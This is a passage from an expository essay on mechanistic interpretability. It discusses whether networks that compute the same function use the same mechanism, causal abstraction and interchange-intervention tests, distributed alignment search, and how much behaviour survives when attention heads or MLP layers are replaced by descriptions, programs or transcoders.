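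In a second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock, though possible, does not arise naturally. They studied what reaches the first layer of neurons after attention. If the clock were right, the points there should lie on the rim of a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as in a pizza, even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A network that receives its two inputs side by side, without adding them, produced a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened torus, so they argue that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle.

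Their own measurements still show some difference between the networks. On Zhong and colleagues' test of small changes to the inputs, the distance between networks with constant and ordinary attention was 0.775, compared with a maximum of 1.35 between any two of the four designs. The paper's tables label this a very strong difference, although the test can't classify every individual network. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also respond to *a* + *b* directly, which suggests that attention does some of the multiplication that a clock requires. The most likely interpretation is that these networks mostly use the pizza method in their first layer, with a little of the clock method. No outside group seems to have published a direct reply.

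### Sameness depends on the level

Whether two of these networks work in the same way depends on how closely we look:

| What we compare | Networks labelled clock and pizza |
|---|---|
| Answers | Identical |
| General template | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Scores | Different in Zhong and colleagues' two main examples, but with much overlap in larger samples |
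| Individual weights | Different, as they also are between two pizza networks trained from different starting points |

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the input weights follow a wave that jumps between a high and a low value, rather than the smooth wave earlier researchers had described. The waves' frequencies and timing still fit together as in the earlier work. In networks that Swaroop built by hand, jumping input waves worked slightly better with ReLU neurons, and smooth ones worked better with neurons that square their input, so the type of neuron may determine the wave's shape.

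Ordinary programs have levels too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is one version of it, and each use of Adam needs a learning rate. Two engineers who use Adam with different learning rates are running the same algorithm if the description stops at Adam, but different algorithms if it includes the learning rate.

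Some claims of sameness are still better than others. At the coarsest level, all correct programs for a function are the same, so a claim about a shared mechanism has to predict something beyond the answers. McCracken and colleagues' template does, since it predicts how the number of frequencies grows and which wrong answers get high scores. Geiger and colleagues require that outputs match and that interventions on the system have the effects the algorithm predicts. Even then, researchers can sometimes fit several algorithms to one network.

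### Programs that reveal more than their answers

If a program's outputs don't reveal how it works, a programmer might hope to publish the program and still keep its workings secret. An *obfuscator* scrambles a program without changing what it does. Ideally, the scrambled program would be a *virtual black box*, meaning that whatever someone can efficiently do with it, they could also do with access to its inputs and outputs alone (*On Quantum Obfuscation*, 2016). In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

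Their proof constructs functions that any program for them must give away. In a simplified version, the function contains three long secret numbers, called the key, the reply and the message. It has two operations:

- *Look up* takes a number. It returns the reply if the number is the key, and 0 otherwise.
- *Examine* takes a program and runs it on the key for a limited time. If the program outputs the reply, *examine* returns the message. Otherwise it returns 0.

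Someone who can only call these operations will almost certainly see only 0. If the key has 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. *Examine* doesn't help, because it requires a program that turns the key into the reply, and the caller knows neither number.

Someone who has the code can pass its *look up* part to *examine*, however badly that part is scrambled. The *look up* part turns the key into the reply, so *examine* returns the message. This works even for someone who understands none of the program. No obfuscator can prevent it, because the scrambled program must still do what the original did.

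We can conclude little about most ordinary programs from the theorem. *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes* calls the functions contrived and stresses that the result only rules out a single method that works for all functions. Researchers have since found methods for some limited kinds of functions. The problem is trivial for modular addition, because anyone can try all 3,481 pairs and write the answers in a table. A program that only looks up answers in that table reveals nothing beyond those answers.

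The impossibility may extend well beyond contrived cases, though. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) considers a weaker kind of obfuscation, which only has to make equivalent programs of the same size look alike. If this weaker kind is possible for all circuits, then virtual black boxes are impossible for many functions that cryptographers use every day, at least when an attacker has some additional information.

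The theorem also doesn't show that code is easy to understand, because the person who extracts the message still knows nothing about how the scrambled program works.

### A microprocessor as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how far complete access to a mechanism helps researchers understand it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, down to individual transistors while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. Then they applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

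Disabling transistors one at a time showed that some were necessary for only one of the games. Such a transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two bits, and the other games happen to run without it, so a neuroscientist who called it a Donkey Kong transistor would be mistaken. The activity of other transistors closely followed the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although an engineer would not say that their job is to represent brightness.

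Engineers describe the chip in terms of registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that fetch and decode instructions. The analyses found real patterns in the data but did not produce that description. This shows that a researcher can have all the internal variables and still not know which combinations of them matter. Jonas and Kording used standard methods and only three games, so their result doesn't rule out success with other methods. A researcher who could write test programs for the chip would probably learn much more.

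Unlike a neuroscientist, Zhong and colleagues knew exactly what function their networks computed, so they could write down a formula for the clock and another for the pizza, and check which fitted the scores better. A specification can therefore help people find a mechanism even though it doesn't determine one.

### Whether the mechanism matters

In *Explanatory Autonomy*, the philosopher of science James Woodward (2021) gives a condition under which an explanation can leave out lower-level details, such as how a module works. These details are *conditionally irrelevant* to an effect if, once the higher-level variables have their values, further changes to the details make no difference to that effect. For instance, once we know the list in a queue, the start position makes no difference to what *front* returns. On this view, an explanation of what *front* returns loses nothing by omitting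 the start position.

We may need to study a mechanism to know whether Woodward's condition lets us ignore it. On the 12-number circle, 1 + 1 and 4 + 10 both give 2. In a clock, the sum alone fixes the score of the correct answer, which is 1 for both pairs. In a single pizza, the score is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the sum isn't enough. To know whether the sum is the right higher-level variable, someone has to find out which procedure the network uses, or at least test many pairs.

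The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can use a model to understand the world without knowing how it is implemented. In her view, the limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. A network that classifies skin lesions can help doctors understand skin cancer if independent research supports the connection between a lesion's appearance and the disease, even if nobody understands how the network's weights produce its classifications.

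A critic can reply that the evidence for the link may depend on the mechanism. Suppose doctors usually place a ruler beside a suspicious lesion before they photograph it, and the network learns to recognise rulers. It would do well on photographs from the same clinics, but what researchers know about lesions and cancer would not support its answers. Sullivan could fairly answer that this is link uncertainty again, but one way to reduce that uncertainty is to look inside the network. Her argument is also about understanding skin cancer, which is a different problem from predicting what the network will do with an unusual photograph.

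In his *Research agenda*, Erik Jenner makes a practical case for studying mechanisms. He grants that a simple program with almost the same behaviour as a network would be very useful even if it used an entirely different algorithm. But he conjectures that, for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure is the most practical way to get an approximation that stays accurate across many inputs. Someone who needs an approximation only for a narrow range of inputs could train a smaller model to imitate the network on that range, but would have no guarantee that the model matches the network on other inputs. Jenner considers the conjecture plausible but offers little evidence for it.

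Modular addition is an easy counterexample to the idea that what a module does reveals how it works. Neural networks can learn to do it with different algorithms, including two called the Clock and the Pizza. "Add and take the remainder" predicts every answer either algorithm gives, but it doesn't describe how either one computes the answer. Jenner's conjecture is about functions with no such short description, though, so this example is only weak evidence against it.

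A more serious problem comes from an experiment by Swaroop, who trained networks to add modulo 97 on examples in which 30% of the answers were wrong. On pairs they had not seen, these networks were right only 0.40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then read off the main frequency and phase of each neuron's weights and replaced the weights with ideal waves. The repaired networks got 95.8% of the same pairs right. The original networks therefore contained most of a correct procedure, though nobody could have told this from their answers.

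The ideal waves, however, fail almost completely to approximate the bad networks' behaviour. The two versions can both be right on at most 0.4% of the pairs and both be wrong on at most 4.2%, so they agree on at most 4.6%. Swaroop was looking for a hidden algorithm, not trying to imitate the networks. The same replacement also works very well on networks trained without wrong answers. But a description can preserve the most orderly part of a network's structure and still miss the irregularities that determine what the network does.

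## How is a specification of a network part tested?

A programmer can test a queue by calling *add*, *front* and *remove* and checking the results. The parts of a trained network have no such interface, so a researcher testing a specification of one part has to propose where that part is as well as what it does. If the test fails, either proposal could be wrong.

### The search for boundaries

An attention head can do more than one job, even though it has its own weights and so looks like a natural module. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found heads that copy the right name to the output. When they switched these heads off, other heads that had contributed little to the answer replaced much of their contribution. A specification of these backup heads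 based only on normal runs would have missed this.

The steps of an algorithm may not line up with a network's layers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and looked for the quantities that each of its 12 layers passed on. Up to layer 4, they could find and change each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. The layers in between seemed to hold different partial results for different inputs. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, but no layer boundary separated the first addition from the second.

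Many researchers now look for *directions*, which are weighted sums of neurons' activations, such as 0.8 times one plus 0.6 times another. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, game playing and factual recall that found usable variables this way. They know of no variable in a pretrained language model that needs a non-linear description. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have one, in which the direction of the activations gives a symbol's identity and their size gives its position. The language-model studies assumed from the start that linear methods would find whatever was there, so they could have missed variables of this kind.

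Researchers can also divide a network's weights instead of its activations. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues published a method for finding components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input. They demonstrated it on toy models.

### Testing from the inside

The theory of *causal abstraction* gives an exact standard for such proposals. Let *L* be the network and *H* the proposed algorithm. A researcher has to supply two maps. The abstraction map τ sends the values of the network's variables to values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω sends each intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm. If Run(*L*, *i*) stands for the values of all the variables in *L* after intervention *i*, the requirement is that

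τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention in some chosen set. This is the commuting condition for closure, except that each route now starts with an intervention.

Choosing an input also counts as an intervention. If the researcher intervenes only by choosing inputs and compares only the final answers, the equation requires only that the network and the algorithm produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Each intervention on an internal variable adds a requirement, so the test can distinguish even contextually equivalent modules.

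Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed this relation in 2017 under the name *exact transformation*. Their version compares probabilities, and a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern noticed this weakness in 2019, as *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes. For example, suppose every input in the chosen distribution has *b* = 0. Then a network that passes on *a* alone matches an algorithm that passes on *a* + *b*, as long as no intervention changes *b*. Beckers and Halpern's *uniform transformation* prevents this by requiring a match for every distribution over the network's inputs.

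Beckers and Halpern also defined *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables and no two groups overlap. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate it. One neuron computes how far *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂, another computes how far *x*₂ exceeds *x*₁, and both turn negative results into zero. Their outputs are equal only when the inputs are equal, so together the two neurons can represent a yes-or-no variable, "same". The map from the neurons to this variable discards the size of the difference between the inputs.

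Such a map may merge two detailed values only if they have the same later effects, and the same rule applies to merging states of a Markov chain. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the *abstract invariance condition* and illustrate it with three insurance plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 as "cheap", switching a customer to a cheap plan has no definite effect, because the approval rate could be either 90% or 10%.

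Xia and Bareinboim's remedy is to treat "cheap" as a random choice between the two plans, but the result then depends on how often each plan is chosen. In their example, one company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so its customers with cheap plans have 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of their claims approved. The other company sells plan 2 four times as often as plan 1, which lowers the approval rate to 26%. Similarly, if a researcher merges activations that later layers treat differently, the effect of the merged value depends on the mix of activations.

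### Swapping part of a sum

Researchers can intervene on a network in endless ways, but most would set its neurons to values with no clear meaning. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used *interchange interventions*. In these, the researcher runs the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, replaces some activations in the base run with those from the source run, and lets the base run finish.

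Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by first computing *s* = *a* + *b* and then *s* + *c*. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it returns 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), *s* = 9. If we replace *s* in the base run with this value, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12.

A network that works this way must have some activations that produce 12 when a researcher copies them across. The table shows three networks I made up. Each has two hidden neurons and always gives the right total.

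| First neuron; second neuron | Base values | Source values | Output after copying the first | Output after copying the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b*; *c* | 3; 3 | 9; 6 | 12 | 9 |
| *a*; *b* + *c* | 1; 5 | 4; 11 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.8(*a* + *b*) − 0.6*c*; 0.6(*a* + *b*) + 0.8*c* | 0.6; 4.2 | 3.6; 10.2 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

In the first network, the first neuron corresponds to *s*. Copying the second neuron of the second network also produces 12, but this is a coincidence. That neuron holds *b* + *c*, so the network computes 1 + 5 + 6, which equals the algorithm's 4 + 5 + 3. If we change the source to (4, 5, 7), the algorithm still returns 12 but the second network returns 13.

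The test therefore needs more than one pair of inputs. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the swap. If *a*, *b* and *c* can each be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. The first neuron of the first network scores 100%. In the second network, copying the first neuron works only when *b* is the same in the base and the source (10% of pairs), and copying the second works only when *a* − *c* is the same in both (6.7%).

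Researchers often use a *probe* instead, a small model they train to read a value from the activations. A probe can succeed by using information that the network never uses. If we added a third neuron that held *c* but had no connection to the output, a probe could read *c* from it perfectly, but swapping its value would change nothing, just as with the old 7 left in slot 0 of the array queue.

Interchange interventions are limited to values that some input produces. With digits as inputs, *s* is never more than 18, so a perfect score doesn't measure how the network would respond if someone set *s* to 50.

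### Distributed alignment search

The third network in the table fails on nearly every pair, whichever neuron we copy. Yet its two neurons contain *s* and *c*, just mixed together. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be their activations. Then

- *y*₁ = 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂ always equals *s*
- *y*₂ = −0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂ always equals *c*.

These two formulas rotate the plane of activations by about 37 degrees. In the base run *y*₁ and *y*₂ are 3 and 3, and in the source run they are 9 and 6. Replacing only the base run's *y*₁ with the source run's gives 9 and 3. Rotating back gives activations of 5.4 and 7.8, from which the network outputs 12. No rotation works for the second network, because *a* + *b* can't be computed from only *a* and *b* + *c*.

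I knew the right rotation because I had built the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how to learn it with a method called *distributed alignment search*. The rotation is the alignment map, and the search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a base and a source, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap.
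2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations at one layer.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves towards the algorithm's answer.

The search changes only the rotation. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so the network can't learn anything from the search. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of coordinates. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used an older approach, *interchange intervention training*, which builds a boundary into the network instead of finding one. It trains the weights until the network has the causal structure the researchers want.

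Researchers usually chose rotations because they lose no information, are easy to undo, and can be adjusted by gradient descent with standard software. Rotations also fit the common belief that networks store concepts as directions. The method would work in principle with any smooth invertible function, but Geiger and colleagues noted that efficient versions would be harder to build. I think rotations have another advantage: they can only form weighted sums, so they can do little of the algorithm's computation themselves.

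*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes an algorithm before looking for it in the network.

### Same or different, twice over

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the network must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The right answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). They trained a three-layer network, which solved the task perfectly on objects it had not seen before. Then they tested three algorithms that all give the right answers. The table shows the accuracy for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates for each variable. Random guessing would score 0.50.

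| What the algorithm computes along the way | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first algorithm fits the first layer perfectly but no longer fits by the third, presumably because the network has already combined the two comparisons. Rotation made a large difference. The best match Geiger and colleagues found by searching groups of neurons scored 0.60 in layer 1, and the groups closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

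They also checked whether the coordinates for "the first pair is the same" were just storing the objects. They used a second rotation to look for the first object's identity inside those coordinates, and it scored 0.51. The coordinates apparently stored the relation but not the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm being tested used two facts, whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle", and whether the sentences contained a negation. This algorithm also scored 1.00, at layer 9. But the coordinates for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. So the network could have been representing the two words separately and comparing them later. A perfect score for a variable doesn't show that the network has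 discarded the details from which that variable could be computed.

The published scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs, scored on the same data that trained the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the stricter practice of scoring a learned map on new interventions. As another check, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights that couldn't do the task. The search failed on small networks, but accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so a search over a large enough hidden layer can find accidental structure.

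For larger models, the score often falls between chance and 100%. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may then be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Their method divides the inputs among several algorithms. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial algorithm, which has no intermediate steps and so can't fail. In program terms, this adds a precondition to each algorithm. A researcher can always raise the accuracy by explaining fewer inputs. On an arithmetic task and a logic task, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than single algorithms did at every level of accuracy.

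### What it means to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long faced a version of this problem in asking what makes it true that a brain or another physical system carries out a particular computation. An early answer was that the system's states must match the computation's states and change in step with them. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the computation's parts must also correspond to parts of the system, with matching causal relations between them.

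Geiger and colleagues make this reply precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They say that a system implements an algorithm if two steps lead from the system to the algorithm. The first is a *translation*, which re-expresses the system in new variables without losing information, as a rotation does. The second is a *constructive abstraction*, which groups the new variables and discards detail. The network in the experiment with pairs implements the first algorithm in this sense, although no sets of its neurons correspond to the algorithm's variables.

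The account also helps to explain how an internal variable can represent something. For example, the variable for whether the second pair is the same carries information about the pair, and the network uses that information to reach its answer. The variable can also be wrong. If a researcher sets it to "different" when the objects are the same, the network gives the wrong answer, as a person who had misjudged the pair would.

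The account has the awkward consequence that a circuit can implement an algorithm without separately computing one of its intermediate results. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for the same task that has two internal variables. One records whether the first pair is the same, but nothing else uses it. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Neither variable records whether the second pair is the same, but we can work it out from the two together. If the first pair is the same, the answer is yes exactly when the second pair is the same too. If the first pair is different, the answer is yes exactly when the second pair is different too. So there is a translation under which the circuit implements the algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time.

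This translation requires strange interventions. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair were different, one has to change the idle variable and also rewrite the rule for the other variable so that it indicates whether the last two inputs differ.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm if such translations are allowed, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child has learned to use the algorithm to compare two shapes or two faces, we would expect the child to be able to compare two arrows as well. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task.

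I find the distinction reasonable, but it means that the claim "this network implements that algorithm" is incomplete until someone specifies which translations are allowed.

### Discovering an algorithm instead of proposing one

All of these tests require a proposed algorithm, which is easy to come up with for addition but very hard for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus and colleagues study when the algorithm's variables can be learned from measurements alone. They assume that all influence between the detailed variables passes through a small number of hidden *factors*, each completely determined by some of those variables.

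Suppose there are six variables and two factors. The first factor depends on variables 1 and 2 and affects 4 and 5. The second depends on 2 and 3 and affects 5 and 6. An observer who can't see the factors could still discover these influences:

| Variable | Variables it influences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 6 |

The list for variable 2 combines the lists for variables 1 and 3, which suggests that variable 2 feeds two factors while the others feed one each. Variables that feed only one factor are called *anchors*. Without variables 1 and 3, one factor would account for the remaining row just as well.

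Saulus and colleagues prove four things about such systems:

- The factors form a uniform transformation of the detailed variables. When someone fixes a detailed variable, the matching intervention changes the rule for every factor that depends on it.
- If each factor has at least one anchor among its inputs and one among its outputs, the table of influences determines which variables belong to which factor.
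- The values of a factor remain open to relabelling by any invertible function. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, only its scale and zero point remain open.
- If the learned rules are smooth enough, a better score in training guarantees a smaller limit on the abstraction's error.

Getting the table of influences from data requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured variable affects several measured ones. It also requires knowing the number of factors in advance.

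In simulated systems that met the conditions for recovering factors up to scale and zero point, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in their 96 neurons. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The clearest match was between one factor and whether the number is even, with a correlation of 0.80. Divisibility by 3 alone scored only 0.32.

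The method therefore found something related to the task. But these scores, like a probe's, measure only association. Saulus and colleagues did not test whether changing a discovered factor changes the network's behaviour in the expected way, and leave this to future work.

### Matching the parts one by one

A specification of one part covers only a fraction of a system, and researchers' detailed models of different parts may not fit together. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends abstraction to this case by mapping each detailed model to its own region of one coarser model. Its example joins a study of hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes to another of wolves, eagles and two species of deer. The paper doesn't apply the idea to neural networks.

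*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives the various definitions a common language. It describes a model by the *queries* it can be used to answer, such as what the output would be if someone set *s* to a given value. An abstraction pairs queries about the algorithm with queries about the network. Summarising the network's input and then applying the algorithm's query must give the same result as applying the network's query and then summarising the output. The paper shows that exact transformations, constructive abstractions and the versions based on interchange interventions and rotations are all special cases of this pattern. The common language doesn't make any particular claim about a network easier to verify.

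Lorenz and Tull's framework also leads to a stricter requirement, *mechanism-level* abstraction, under which each step of the algorithm must have its own counterpart in the network. Constructive abstraction only compares what happens after an intervention. For the sum *a* + *b* + *c*, mechanism-level abstraction would require one set of the network's components to compute *a* + *b* and another to add *c*. This requirement is closer to what programmers do when they verify modules separately and then combine the proofs. Lorenz and Tull prove that whether a constructive abstraction meets it depends on how the abstraction groups the network's variables. They leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction would meet it.

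## What is lost when network parts are replaced by descriptions?

An interchange intervention copies in values that the network computed on another input. A harder test of a description is to replace part of the network with it and run the rest as usual. How much of the original behaviour remains depends on the part replaced, the inputs and what the researchers compare the result with.

### A head that suppresses copying

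*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and unusually thorough test of a description of one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The paper describes the head's main job in one sentence: if earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct "war" more likely.

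The head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier *tokens* (words or pieces of words). McDougall and colleagues removed whatever the description doesn't cover, in two steps:

1. They kept the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and replaced the others with their averages.
2. From each contribution they had kept, they retained only the component that lowers the score of that same token.

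They ran the altered model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, and measured how far its predictions moved from the original ones using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Let *D* be the average divergence with the stripped-down head, and *D*₀ the average divergence when the head's whole direct contribution to the output is replaced with its mean. The share explained, 1 − *D*/*D*₀, was 76.9%. With only the first step applied it was 95.2%, and with only the second it was 81.1%, so the description misses more about what the head writes than about which tokens it attends to. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

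The stripped-down head still used the original's attention weights, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. The 76.9% is therefore the share of the head's effect that fits the description, and someone who had only the description could not have reproduced that much.

### Python programs for attention patterns

Code is a stricter kind of description because it has to run without the attention head. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write Python programs that take a text and return a head's *attention pattern*, the weight each token gives to each of the others. The programs replaced only this pattern, and the head's own parameters still determined what information it carried from one token to another.

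Hayes and colleagues scored each program by comparing its weight for every pair of tokens with the head's, then dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The best available programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, so the programs seem to capture common patterns better than the peculiarities of single heads.

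They then replaced heads in order, starting with the best matches. On simple stories like those Claude had worked from, replacing a quarter of the heads raised *perplexity* by as little as 16% on average across three models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. On six question-answering tasks, the models could lose 30% to 40% of their original attention patterns without doing significantly worse.

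These results look less impressive when compared with deleting the heads. In TinyLlama, setting the same heads' output to zero did no more damage than replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of the heads. On the question-answering tasks, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. The programs did better than deletion only on the heads that came later in the order, and in GPT-2 and Llama on perplexity. Programs of the wrong type did much more damage than deletion, raising perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads.

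### Self-repair

Deletion is an awkward baseline, however, because later parts of a network may behave differently once an earlier part is gone. Researchers call this *self-repair*. One example is the backup heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair on a larger scale. After researchers deleted one layer's attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over their function.

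Suppose a head adds 5 points to the score of the right answer. Deleting it makes a later head add 4 points more than before, so the score falls by only 1. A deletion test would make the first head look nearly useless, although it normally adds 5 points. *The Hydra Effect* compares direct contribution with the effect of deletion and finds that these two measures of importance agree much less than one would expect.

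Copy suppression accounts for some of this repair. Suppose a copying head adds 5 points to a name's score, and the suppressing head subtracts 2 because earlier parts predict that name. If the copying head is deleted, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 5. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in Wang's task to the head they studied and another like it. The suppressing head follows the same rule before and after the deletion, so someone with a full specification of that head could predict this repair.

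Repair is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured repair on a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text and found it for many attention heads in later layers, though deleting those heads still had a small effect.

Deletion can also exaggerate how much a part contributes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines *induction heads*, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Deleting the five strongest in each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of repetition. Each set of five belonged to a larger group of heads. In four models, the damage from deleting the five plus the damage from deleting the rest of the group was well over the damage from deleting the whole group. If an effect needs two heads, deleting either one destroys all of it, and adding the two results counts it twice.

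McDougall and colleagues' 76.9% figure largely avoids these problems because they altered only the head's direct contribution to the output, so no later part of the network could respond to the change.

### Replacing every feed-forward layer

A transformer layer also contains a *feed-forward layer*, or MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. One MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to describe. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used *transcoders* to imitate these layers in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP but has many more units, called *features*, and only a few are active at a time. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

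Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used features to build a *replacement model*, a copy of a network in which simpler, more readable parts take the place of some of the originals. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c*‖*w*‖*a*).

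The first sum adds up, over the layers, the squared difference between the MLP's true output *y* and the imitation *ŷ*. The second runs over the features, where *a* is a feature's activation, ‖*w*‖ is the size of its outgoing weights, and λ and *c* are constants that the researchers choose. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a feature with *c*‖*w*‖*a* = 0.5 adds 0.46λ to the sum, one with 3 adds 0.995λ, and one with 6 adds hardly any more. The second sum is therefore close to a fixed penalty for every active feature.

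Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active for each token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active for each token, and an error of 21.7%.

With all the MLPs replaced and attention running as usual, the 18-layer replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took the prompts from varied public text but included only those where the original was right and less than 80% confident. Leaving out the easy cases probably lowered the figure, while leaving out the original's mistakes may have raised it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still gives about 50% for replacement models of this kind. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a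 model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used prompts written for its own study of how AI agents use memory, and a narrow set of prompts is much easier to match.

A transcoder that matches the original's outputs may still work differently, as the clock and pizza networks did. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in which the prompt asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, show a chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduces them all to features in layer 1. That is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept layer by layer, the replacement leaves out those steps.

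### Error terms

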